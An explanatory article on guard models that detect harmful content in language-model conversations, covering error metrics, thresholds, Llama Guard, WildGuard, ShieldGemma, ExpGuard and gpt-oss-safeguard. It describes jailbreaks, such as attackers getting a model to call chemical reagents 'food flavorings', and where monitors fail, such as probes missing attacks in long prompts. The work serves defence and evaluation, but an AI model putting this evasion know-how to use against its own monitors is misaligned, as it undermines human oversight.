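# Guards that detect and redirect harmful content in conversations with language models

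## What a guard does and how its errors are counted

A guard is a program that watches a conversation with a language model and intervenes when harmful content appears. It is separate from the main model, the language model that talks with the user. Developers use guards to detect hateful or sexual material, requests for help with weapons or hacking, and users who write about harming themselves. Other names for a guard include guardrail, safety classifier, moderation model and monitor. A written harm policy, which may be pages of rules or only a list of categories, defines what the guard must flag.

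Some guards are themselves language models. Others are much smaller classifiers, programs that only assign a text to a category or give it a score.

### Why developers add a guard

Developers already train main models to refuse harmful requests, but the training leaves gaps. Users can get past a system's safeguards with prompting methods called jailbreaks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that current refusal training does not hold up well enough against misuse, so their team at Google DeepMind turned to monitoring. Models can also fail without a jailbreak. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine main models to perform harmless tasks, such as translation or summarising, on harmful texts. On the translation task, the models produced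 harmful output for about half of the texts.

A guard offers another chance to catch such cases, and it is easier to maintain than the main model. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, points out that developers can update or replace a guard without retraining the model behind it. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can train a small classifier on examples of it and leave the main model's other behaviour unchanged. Developers can also make the same guard strict in a product for schools and lenient in one for security researchers. A guard is easier to test too, because a program can count its verdicts. Refusals in free text are harder to count because, as Chu and colleagues note, a model sometimes apologises, adds "however" and then supplies the harmful answer.

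This independence is weaker for a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of the text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) explains that a probe depends on how one version of the main model arranges those numbers. A routine update to the main model may therefore require a new probe.

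A guard may also add little to what refusal training already achieves. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared activation monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate and found no overall advantage for the monitors. But when the harmful prompts used persuasion, refusals caught under 5% of them and the monitors caught up to 26%. When the prompts only changed the surface wording, refusals caught 65% and most of the monitors caught less.

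### One message through the system

An input guard checks a user's message before the main model writes anything. If the message meets the guard's trigger, usually a score above a set limit, the system can refuse without running the main model. This early check is limited because it can use only the request. In computer security, for instance, a request from an attacker can look almost the same as one from somebody defending a network.

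If the message passes, the main model processes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a probe can score the activations at each step. The main model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them adds little computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with roughly 350,000 trainable parameters for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. With the probe on its own graphics processor, Beam's output dropped by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output dropped by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

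An output guard reads only the model's reply, while an exchange guard reads it together with the user's message, because some replies make sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who got the main model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The reply alone looks something like a recipe, but an exchange guard also reads the instruction to swap the names. Either kind of guard can check the reply once it is finished or in pieces as the model writes it.

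Developers can also chain guards in a cascade, in which a guard that uses little compute checks every input and passes suspicious ones to a guard that uses more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model ran on fewer than 10% of inputs, and the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

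What the system does after a trigger is the intervention. The main options are these:

- Refuse, by blocking either the message or the finished reply.
- Hold the reply back while further checks run. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, describes this as a mild first step: if the extra check fails, the request stops and the user sees no text at all.
- Stop a reply midway, after the user has read part of it.
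- Redact or rewrite the offending passage, or prompt the main model to try again.
- Pass the request to a different model, which is known as fallback.
- Give the main model advice, so that it writes its answer with the guard's judgement in view.
- Refer the user to human help. In November 2026 OpenAI announced interventions of this sort in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which are meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people toward support.
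- Act against the account. OpenAI may block an individual user of another company's application from its models, and may end the whole company's access if high-risk requests continue, usually after seven days.

A guard can also record the flag for someone to review later. The harm from a mistake varies widely across these options. A reply held back in error delays the user by a few seconds, but a user whom OpenAI blocks in error may stay blocked, because the company states that it currently has no way to unblock an individual user's identifier.

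### A short history

Websites with comment sections had to deal with harmful content long before chatbots did. They relied on human moderators, user reports and filters that searched for forbidden words. Keyword filters are fast and their decisions are easy to explain, but they miss paraphrases and ignore context. Statistical classifiers came next. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores online comments for toxicity.

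*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier for the text going into and coming out of its own language models. The classifier is a small GPT model with eight separate outputs in place of its final layer. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

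Much of the work was finding training examples. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so the team had GPT-3 write synthetic examples to get started. Skewed data also led earlier versions of the classifier to rate the phrase "black women." by itself as hateful with high confidence. The team responded with template sentences that applied the same insult sometimes to a group of people and sometimes to an object such as a blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group alone would be enough for a hateful rating.

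OpenAI still offers a descendant of this classifier for free. *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, lists 13 categories for the current version, which returns a score for each category and an overall verdict.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. If the guard is a language model that answers in words, developers can still get a score from the probability that the model gives to the first token of its verdict, as *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guards for a local linguistic setting, does. The threshold is the score above which the guard triggers. Mozilla.ai's software for calling OpenAI's classifier has a default threshold of 0.5, according to *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, and developers can lower it to block borderline content. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags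 more harmless text.

Five measures recur in the research on guards:

- Recall is the share of harmful content that the guard flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that the guard flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged content that really is harmful.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.
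- Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that still obtain a harmful answer. It describes the main model and the guard together.

For the user, a false positive often means over-refusal, the blocking of a request that deserved an answer.

At a given threshold, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common harm is, because recall is calculated only from harmful content and the false positive rate only from harmless content. Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harm is. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a guard with a recall of 95% flags 95 of them and misses 5. The other 999,900 exchanges are harmless, and the table gives the result for two false positive rates.

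| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 16% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

When harm is rare, the share of flags that are right depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.5%, 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. Even the guard with a tenth of that rate is wrong five times out of six. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to fall below 0.01%. Better recall would barely help, since a guard that caught every harmful exchange would catch only five more.

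Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless here because a guard that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate on these exchanges. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when checking their human labellers, so they measured the labellers' performance by F1 on samples rich in harmful content instead.

Published detectors show the effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors of attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones over all thresholds; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When attacks made up 2% of traffic and the threshold was set to target 80% recall, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. *Harmfulness Propagation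 Dynamics* (2026) reports a guard that flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven test sets. In the million exchanges above, a false alarm rate of 1.5% with the same 95% recall would produce about 15,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.6%.

The share of traffic that is harmful depends on the service and on how broad the harm policy is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic, hundreds of times the rate OpenAI found for hateful threats. At 8%, the guard with the 0.5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 94%. A guard for a broad policy can therefore be useful at an error rate that would make a guard against one rare danger impractical.

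### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Developers use this arithmetic when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues accept some false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, but almost none on ordinary traffic. They pick the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks and 25 times as much as the false positive rate on those security questions.

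A simpler method is to choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Nobody has to label the conversations, because nearly all of them are harmless and the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. If 100 in a million are harmful, catching all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to the flag rate. The developer knows roughly how many users the guard will interrupt, and can compare guards by their recall at the same flag rate.

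The result still depends on which harmless content sets the threshold. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, and at that setting it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test set. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of 3,217 everyday coding sessions. The share flagged can also rise on different content. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a probe with its threshold set on harmless prompts full of alarming words flagged 59% of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks, while the models themselves refused 4% of them.

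A guard's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per exchange or per conversation. If its errors are independent, a guard that wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges will interrupt about 5% of 100-exchange conversations. Alfano and colleagues count whole sessions because one false flag can break off otherwise harmless work, so their 5% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.1%.

### Labelled test sets, red-teaming and live traffic

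Evaluators test guards in three ways, and a good result in one says little about the others.

A labelled test set is a fixed collection of texts that people or language models have already marked as harmful or harmless. It shows how well a guard separates the two, and anyone can repeat the test on another guard. The result applies only to those texts and that harm policy. When Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, their classifier did better on data labelled under OpenAI's categories, while Perspective did better on a set of toxic comments published by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective.

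Guards can also fail badly on data unlike their training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. One flagged 99.8% of attacks, but also 82.4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but caught none of the plainly harmful requests. Because a single average can obscure such failures, Kramár and colleagues report results separately for ordinary traffic, harmless look-alikes, long prompts and jailbreaks. One simple probe in their comparison missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones.

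In red-teaming, testers try to defeat the guard, inventing attacks and adjusting them according to the results. At OpenAI, this revealed faults in the 2022 classifier that its test data had not, such as high hate scores for text that merely contained a "#" sign. For Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's guards against weapons-related requests, Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight forbidden questions and asked for one prompting strategy that would get answers to them all. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer did. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. The team reports the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries because some systems had faced far more attempts than others.

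Replaying old attacks is a weaker test of a guard because the attacker has no chance to work around it. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe over successful attacks that an automated attacker had recorded against Beam without the probe in place, and the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Even so, for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, the probe failed to flag at least one successful attack.

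A shadow deployment, in which the guard scores real conversations without acting on them, shows how much the guard would disrupt the service for its users. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs would have flagged 0.05% of traffic over a month, which is an upper limit on its false positive rate. Recall can't be measured this way, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the guard missed. In the worked example above, the guard misses 5 exchanges in a million, so reviewers reading at random would go through about 200,000 to find one.

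Markov and colleagues at OpenAI partly addressed this in 2022 by sending reviewers mostly messages with high or uncertain classifier scores. About 40% of those messages were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of messages picked at random. The method is poor at finding harmful messages that the classifier scores near zero, so they also included a random sample.

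## Llama Guard: a language model trained to label conversations

Llama Guard is a family of guards from Meta. In the first version, released in December 2023, a fairly small language model reads a harm policy together with a conversation and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Many later text guards share this design. Meta publishes the weights, so developers can run the guard on their own machines and train it further.

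Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama Guard* why they did not reuse Perspective API or OpenAI's classifier. Those services did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. Each service also enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not retrain the service because they could only send it text over the internet.

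### The prompt and the verdict

The input to Llama Guard has four parts:

1. **The task.** A sentence asks the guard to check for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the main model's. By changing a few words, a developer turns an input guard into a guard that judges replies.
2. **The harm policy.** This is a numbered list of categories, with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable in each.
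3. **The conversation.** It can be a single message, one exchange or several.
4. **The output format.** The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe". If it reads "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3.

Llama Guard's score is the probability that the first token of its answer is "unsafe". Each verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", is a single token in its vocabulary, so a developer who needs only the score can save time by stopping the guard after one token. To get a score for one kind of harm, the developer lists only that category in the prompt.

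### Two exchanges worked through

Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 2 includes a harmless exchange in which a user has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux and the main model explains the "kill" command. A keyword filter might well block the exchange because of that word. The developer's software copies both messages into the third part of the prompt and asks the guard to classify the reply. The guard outputs "safe", with no second line. If it had given "unsafe" a probability of, say, 0.02, the score would be far below a threshold of 0.5 and the user would see the reply.

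Inan and colleagues give an example of a harmful conversation. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the main model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's message "safe" because the question breaks no rule on the list. It labels the reply "unsafe" and adds O3, the code for criminal planning. Llama Guard only outputs these labels. The developer's software reads them and intervenes, for example by replacing the reply with a refusal.

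If the developer deletes criminal planning from the policy, the correct label for the same reply becomes "safe", since no remaining rule covers theft. To train the guard for this case, Inan and colleagues removed every category that the text violated from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". In other examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard could not memorize which number stood for which harm.

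### Training and first results

The team built the guard on Llama 2 7B, the smallest of three available sizes, to reduce the cost of running it. They took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's own models wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled both the prompts and the replies. The guard was trained on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, and the rest became a test set.

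The policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts and self-harm for only 89, so the test result for self-harm prompts depends on about two dozen examples.

Inan and colleagues measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a guard's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect guard scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set. On user prompts from Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's classifier 0.764 and Perspective API 0.728. On prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. The third test set, ToxicChat, contains real messages to a public chatbot, and none of the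 three guards had trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest on this set, but reached only 0.626.

Changing the prompt helped a little. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's policy in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each. Further training helped more. After training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

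### Llama Guard 2 and 3

Llama Guard 2, from April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and 11 categories. Meta took the categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, hoping other developers would adopt the same list. To make the guard follow the policy in its prompt more closely, Meta had a larger Llama model rewrite the policy so that the correct label for a text flipped, then trained the guard on the result.

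On Meta's test set of replies, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.915 and a false positive rate of 4.0%. It missed 4% of replies about violent crimes, but 27% of those about child sexual exploitation and 28% of those about self-harm.

Llama Guard 2 left out defamation and false claims about elections because a guard needs current facts to judge them. Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, includes both, although Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* recommends more complex systems for uses where these harms matter a great deal. Llama Guard 3 also has a category for abuse of code-running tools, bringing the total to 14, and works in eight languages. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* describes a smaller model with 13 categories. The next version, Llama Guard 4, can also read images.

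Results are weaker for the extra coverage. For replies in English, Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4%. Recall is 81% in Meta's multilingual test, and the false positive rate is 18% in its test of tool use. If ordinary conversations were as hard to judge as Meta's test set, even a 4% false positive rate would make most flags wrong on a service where harm is rare.

### WildGuard: detecting refusals as well as harm

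A guard that checks only for harm cannot detect over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) use this example in *WildGuard* to argue that refusal needs its own label. Their guard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives each exchange three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Developers can use the third label to measure how often a main model refuses reasonable requests.

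Refusals can be hard to recognise. Searching for typical refusal phrases achieved an F1 of 0.66 on WildGuard's test set, compared with 0.89 for WildGuard and 0.92 for GPT-4. Many of the difficult cases were replies that complied but added warnings, so the WildGuard team had GPT-4 write more of them for training.

WildGuard was also better at classifying prompts disguised by jailbreak tactics, with an F1 of 0.86 compared with 0.46 for Llama Guard 2. On plainly worded prompts, WildGuard scored 0.92 and Llama Guard 2 scored 0.86. WildGuard had trained on thousands of disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, which the team made by collecting tactics from real conversations and applying two to seven of them at a time. Without the harmless ones, a guard might learn to flag any prompt that looks like a jailbreak.

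Rao and colleagues also tested the guards as filters around Tulu 2, an open main model with weak refusal training. Each guard checked 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks, and Tulu's replies to them.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
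| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Aegis-Guard is another open guard of the same type. The result somewhat favours WildGuard, because the test prompts came from the same project whose method the team had used to disguise its training prompts. The team also found that Tulu 2 did about as well without any guard when it had direct safety training on such prompts, with 2.3% of attacks succeeding and 1.2% of the harmless prompts refused. Adding WildGuard to that model reduced the attack success rate to 0.7%.

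### ShieldGemma: one rule at a time

Google's guard takes a different approach to the policy. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters that judge a text against a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and answer "Yes" or "No". In the published tests the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability of each word as the first token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the score is 0.75, and whatever probability the model gives to other words drops out. To check for several harms, a developer asks about each one separately and takes the highest score. This allows a different threshold for each harm, but each extra rule means another run of the guard.

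Most of the training examples were synthetic. The team generated more than 100,000, used an algorithm to select varied ones that were hard for an existing model to classify, and sent 15,000 to human raters. They then made copies in which they replaced a word for one gender, religion or ethnic group with a word for another, so that the guard would treat the groups alike. The larger models performed only slightly better, and the three models' F1 scores on Google's own test prompts were 0.825, 0.828 and 0.830.

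### ExpGuard: finance, medicine and law

General guards can miss harm that only a specialist would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about risk. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts based on them. Three language models from different companies labelled the texts, and the researchers kept only the texts that at least two models put in the same category.

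The resulting guard has 7 billion parameters. On the team's specialist test set of 2,275 examples, its F1 score for prompts was 0.933, compared with 0.844 for WildGuard, 0.711 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.005 for OpenAI's classifier.

ExpGuard had an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same process as the test data. When the team retrained it without the specialist examples, its score for prompts fell to 0.853, about level with WildGuard, while its score for replies fell only from 0.927 to 0.920. The specialist data therefore explains ExpGuard's lead on prompts, but little of its lead on replies.

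### How the guards compare

Choi and colleagues also ran the guards on eight public test sets. The table gives F1 scores on ToxicChat alone, averaged over the public sets, and on the specialist test. ShieldGemma is the 9-billion-parameter version.

| Guard | ToxicChat | Public sets, prompts | Public sets, replies | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.465 |
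| Llama Guard 2 | 0.471 | 0.755 | 0.671 | 0.755 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.537 | 0.789 | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.580 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| WildGuard | 0.707 | 0.842 | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.774 |
| ExpGuard | 0.747 | 0.857 | 0.785 | 0.933 | 0.927 |

Newer guards do better on average, but their ranking changes from column to column. On ToxicChat, the original Llama Guard scores higher than both of its successors. Llama Guard 3 is no better than Llama Guard 2 on public replies, although Meta's own test showed a clear improvement.

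*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, covers more recent guards. They include models from IBM and Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the rules each time it runs. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA. The comparison includes several of NVIDIA's own guards, among them the small model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used.

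Each guard judged 7,232 user prompts from three public test sets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. XSTest is a set for detecting over-refusal. Its authors wrote 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, plus 200 unsafe ones. For each guard Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity, the share of harmless prompts that the guard lets through. (Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

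No guard was best for every purpose. Some caught more unsafe prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis suggests that social platforms and creative tools favour specificity (letting harmless prompts through), and that medical tools and services for children favour recall (catching unsafe prompts).

The company measured latency by sending each guard 450 prompts one at a time and timing the full response, so the results do not show how much a guard would slow down under heavy traffic. It ran nearly all the guards on its own powerful graphics processors, but reached OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so that timing includes the network delay. Users may not notice an input guard's delay if the guard runs alongside the main model. The delay from a guard that checks replies is harder to hide, since the system may have to hold text back until the guard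 has checked it. Artificial Analysis warns that the most accurate guard may cost too much to run on every request.

### Disagreement over labels and policies

Each of these scores measures agreement with somebody's labels, and people often disagree about what is harmful. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. Rao and colleagues report the labellers' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. The guards also did worst on harmful replies, where no model in the comparison, including GPT-4, had an F1 above 0.78. Some of the apparent errors may be cases on which reasonable people disagree.

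Teams usually take the majority label and discard items without one, which makes the test set easier than real conversations. Choi and colleagues report much higher agreement for ExpGuard, with a kappa of 0.89 between the language models' and experts' labels for prompts. But the experts were co-authors, they corrected existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, and they checked only the financial part. One prompt labelled harmful is a request for a risk-free way to bet on price differences between bookmakers, although this is not always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation.

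Harm policies differ even more than labellers do. Under the first Llama Guard's policy, a reply to someone who mentions suicide is unsafe unless it links to health resources, however supportive it is. The published policy for Llama Guard 2 has no such rule and covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. If the main model gave a supportive reply without a link, the reply would therefore be scored as unsafe under the first policy and safe under the second.

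Meta's own results show how much this matters. When the company expanded the policy from six categories to 11 and tested the unchanged original Llama Guard on data labelled accordingly, the guard's F1 for replies dropped from 0.884 to 0.665. Likewise, ShieldGemma's score of 0.173 on ExpGuard's specialist prompts is poor evidence that it cannot understand them, because Google trained it on six kinds of harm, such as hate speech and dangerous content, none of which covers financial fraud or bad legal advice. It did best on the medical prompts, where "dangerous content" sometimes applies.

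Artificial Analysis faced this problem with guards that accept custom rules. It wrote one broad policy for each type of guard and used it on all three test sets. ShieldGemma's rule, for instance, covered more than the four harms Google advertises. These guards' results therefore depend partly on how well Artificial Analysis worded the rules, and a developer with a carefully written policy might get better results.

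### One number for two kinds of error

F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one score, so guards with similar scores can have quite different false alarm rates. On XSTest, Meta measured an F1 of 0.884 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.895 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless items, compared with 8.4% for Llama Guard 2.

Making a guard more intrusive can raise its F1. BeaverTails is a public test set with a lower threshold for unsafe content than Meta's policy. After Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails data, its F1 on that set rose from 0.736 to 0.852, but its false positive rate also rose, from 5.9% to 10.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a developer accepts BeaverTails' definition of harmful content.

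F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest and 0.70 on ToxicChat. A program that flagged every prompt in XSTest would score 0.62, higher than the 0.576 that Choi and colleagues measured for OpenAI's classifier.

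An average score also depends on how the test sets are weighted. Artificial Analysis weights its three test sets equally so that ToxicChat does not dominate the average. One handwritten XSTest prompt therefore counts about as much as 11 real messages from ToxicChat.

### Prompts that do not adapt

Public test sets also become less reliable over time, because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Many guards share training sources. WildGuard, ShieldGemma, ExpGuard and Meta's guards all used conversations published by Anthropic, as did the BeaverTails dataset. Meta found that its training data for Llama Guard 2 overlapped with the BeaverTails test set and had to divide the data again before testing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test prompts to prevent such overlap.

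Even a secret prompt is fixed, whereas a real attacker would change the prompt in response to the guard. ExpGuard's jailbreak tests come closer to a real attack because they include automated methods for writing attacks, but those attacks targeted Qwen2.5, an ordinary main model, and were not designed to get past the guards.

These tests also suggested that some guards were detecting the wrong thing. Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard flagged certain specialist requests more often when a jailbreak disguised them. Choi and colleagues suspect that the guards missed the harm in the original requests and reacted only to the odd form of the disguised ones. If so, their higher detection rate is little evidence of how they would handle an attack that reads like an ordinary question.

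The team then added 270 specialist jailbreaks to the training data, all written by an automated method called AutoDAN-Turbo. The retrained guard clearly beat all the others, but AutoDAN-Turbo was also one of the four methods in the test. For that method, at least, the improvement shows that a guard can learn a known style of attack, which is useful, but not that it can stop a new one.

Some evaluators now include attacks in their tests of main models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public test sets with one that applies common jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably.

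## gpt-oss-safeguard: a guard that reads the rules each time

Llama Guard accepts a harm policy in its prompt, but Meta trained it on a fixed set of harms, and it gives its verdict without reasoning first. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guards trained to apply whatever policy a developer writes and to reason about the content before giving a verdict. They have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters and handle only text. Both are versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models with downloadable weights.

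OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the gpt-oss-safeguard models with classifiers like the one in its moderation service. Such a classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the policy from them, without being given its text. If the policy changes, the developer must retrain the classifier, often on newly labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy, and the new wording applies from the next call. Developers can also build a guard where no labelled examples exist. OpenAI suggests finding posts about cheating on a game forum, or fake reviews on a review site.

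### What goes in and what comes out

The developer puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for standing instructions, and the content to be judged in the user's message. The model writes out its reasoning in a separate channel, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, which may be a single digit, the code of the violated rule, or a code with a short explanation. The developer can set reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher effort makes the model more thorough but slower.

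OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and is not a violation, and a few borderline examples. It advises policy writers to avoid words such as "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The model can work with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best.

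A developer can make this guard stricter by rewriting the policy, without changing a score threshold. The guide's sample spam policy, for instance, puts unsolicited advertisements at level 2 and attempts to get a password under false pretences at level 4, so the developer can choose a different intervention for each.

### One post under two policies

Suppose someone posts this on a forum: "Anyone who turns up the smoothing on their aimbot never gets banned." An aimbot is a cheating program that aims the player's weapon, and smoothing makes its movements look more human. The post could be a complaint about cheaters or a tip for them.

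The game's publisher runs one forum, where a post violates the policy if it reveals how to keep a cheat from being detected, whatever the poster's purpose. A guard that applies this rule correctly would reason that the post names a setting that is supposed to prevent bans, and that the purpose does not matter. It would output 1, for a violation.

Players who campaign against cheating run another forum. Their policy prohibits posts that offer cheats or encourage people to use them, and explicitly permits reports of cheats that escape detection. Under this policy, the guard should reason that the post neither offers nor recommends a cheat, and output 0.

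A classifier trained on examples of the publisher's rule would keep flagging the post on the second forum until someone retrained it. Llama Guard's standard categories do not cover cheating in games.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to classify each text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if all its labels matched the reference labels.

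For the public tests, OpenAI used two datasets. The prompt contained OpenAI's current internal policies for the data that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, and a short handwritten policy for ToxicChat. The table also includes Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the open models, and gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model at the time.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 data | F1, ToxicChat |
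|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

A score of 46.3% is better than it sounds. A guard that was right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would be right on every policy in a set of seven only 48% of the time. The report does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot convert the score into a recall or a false positive rate.

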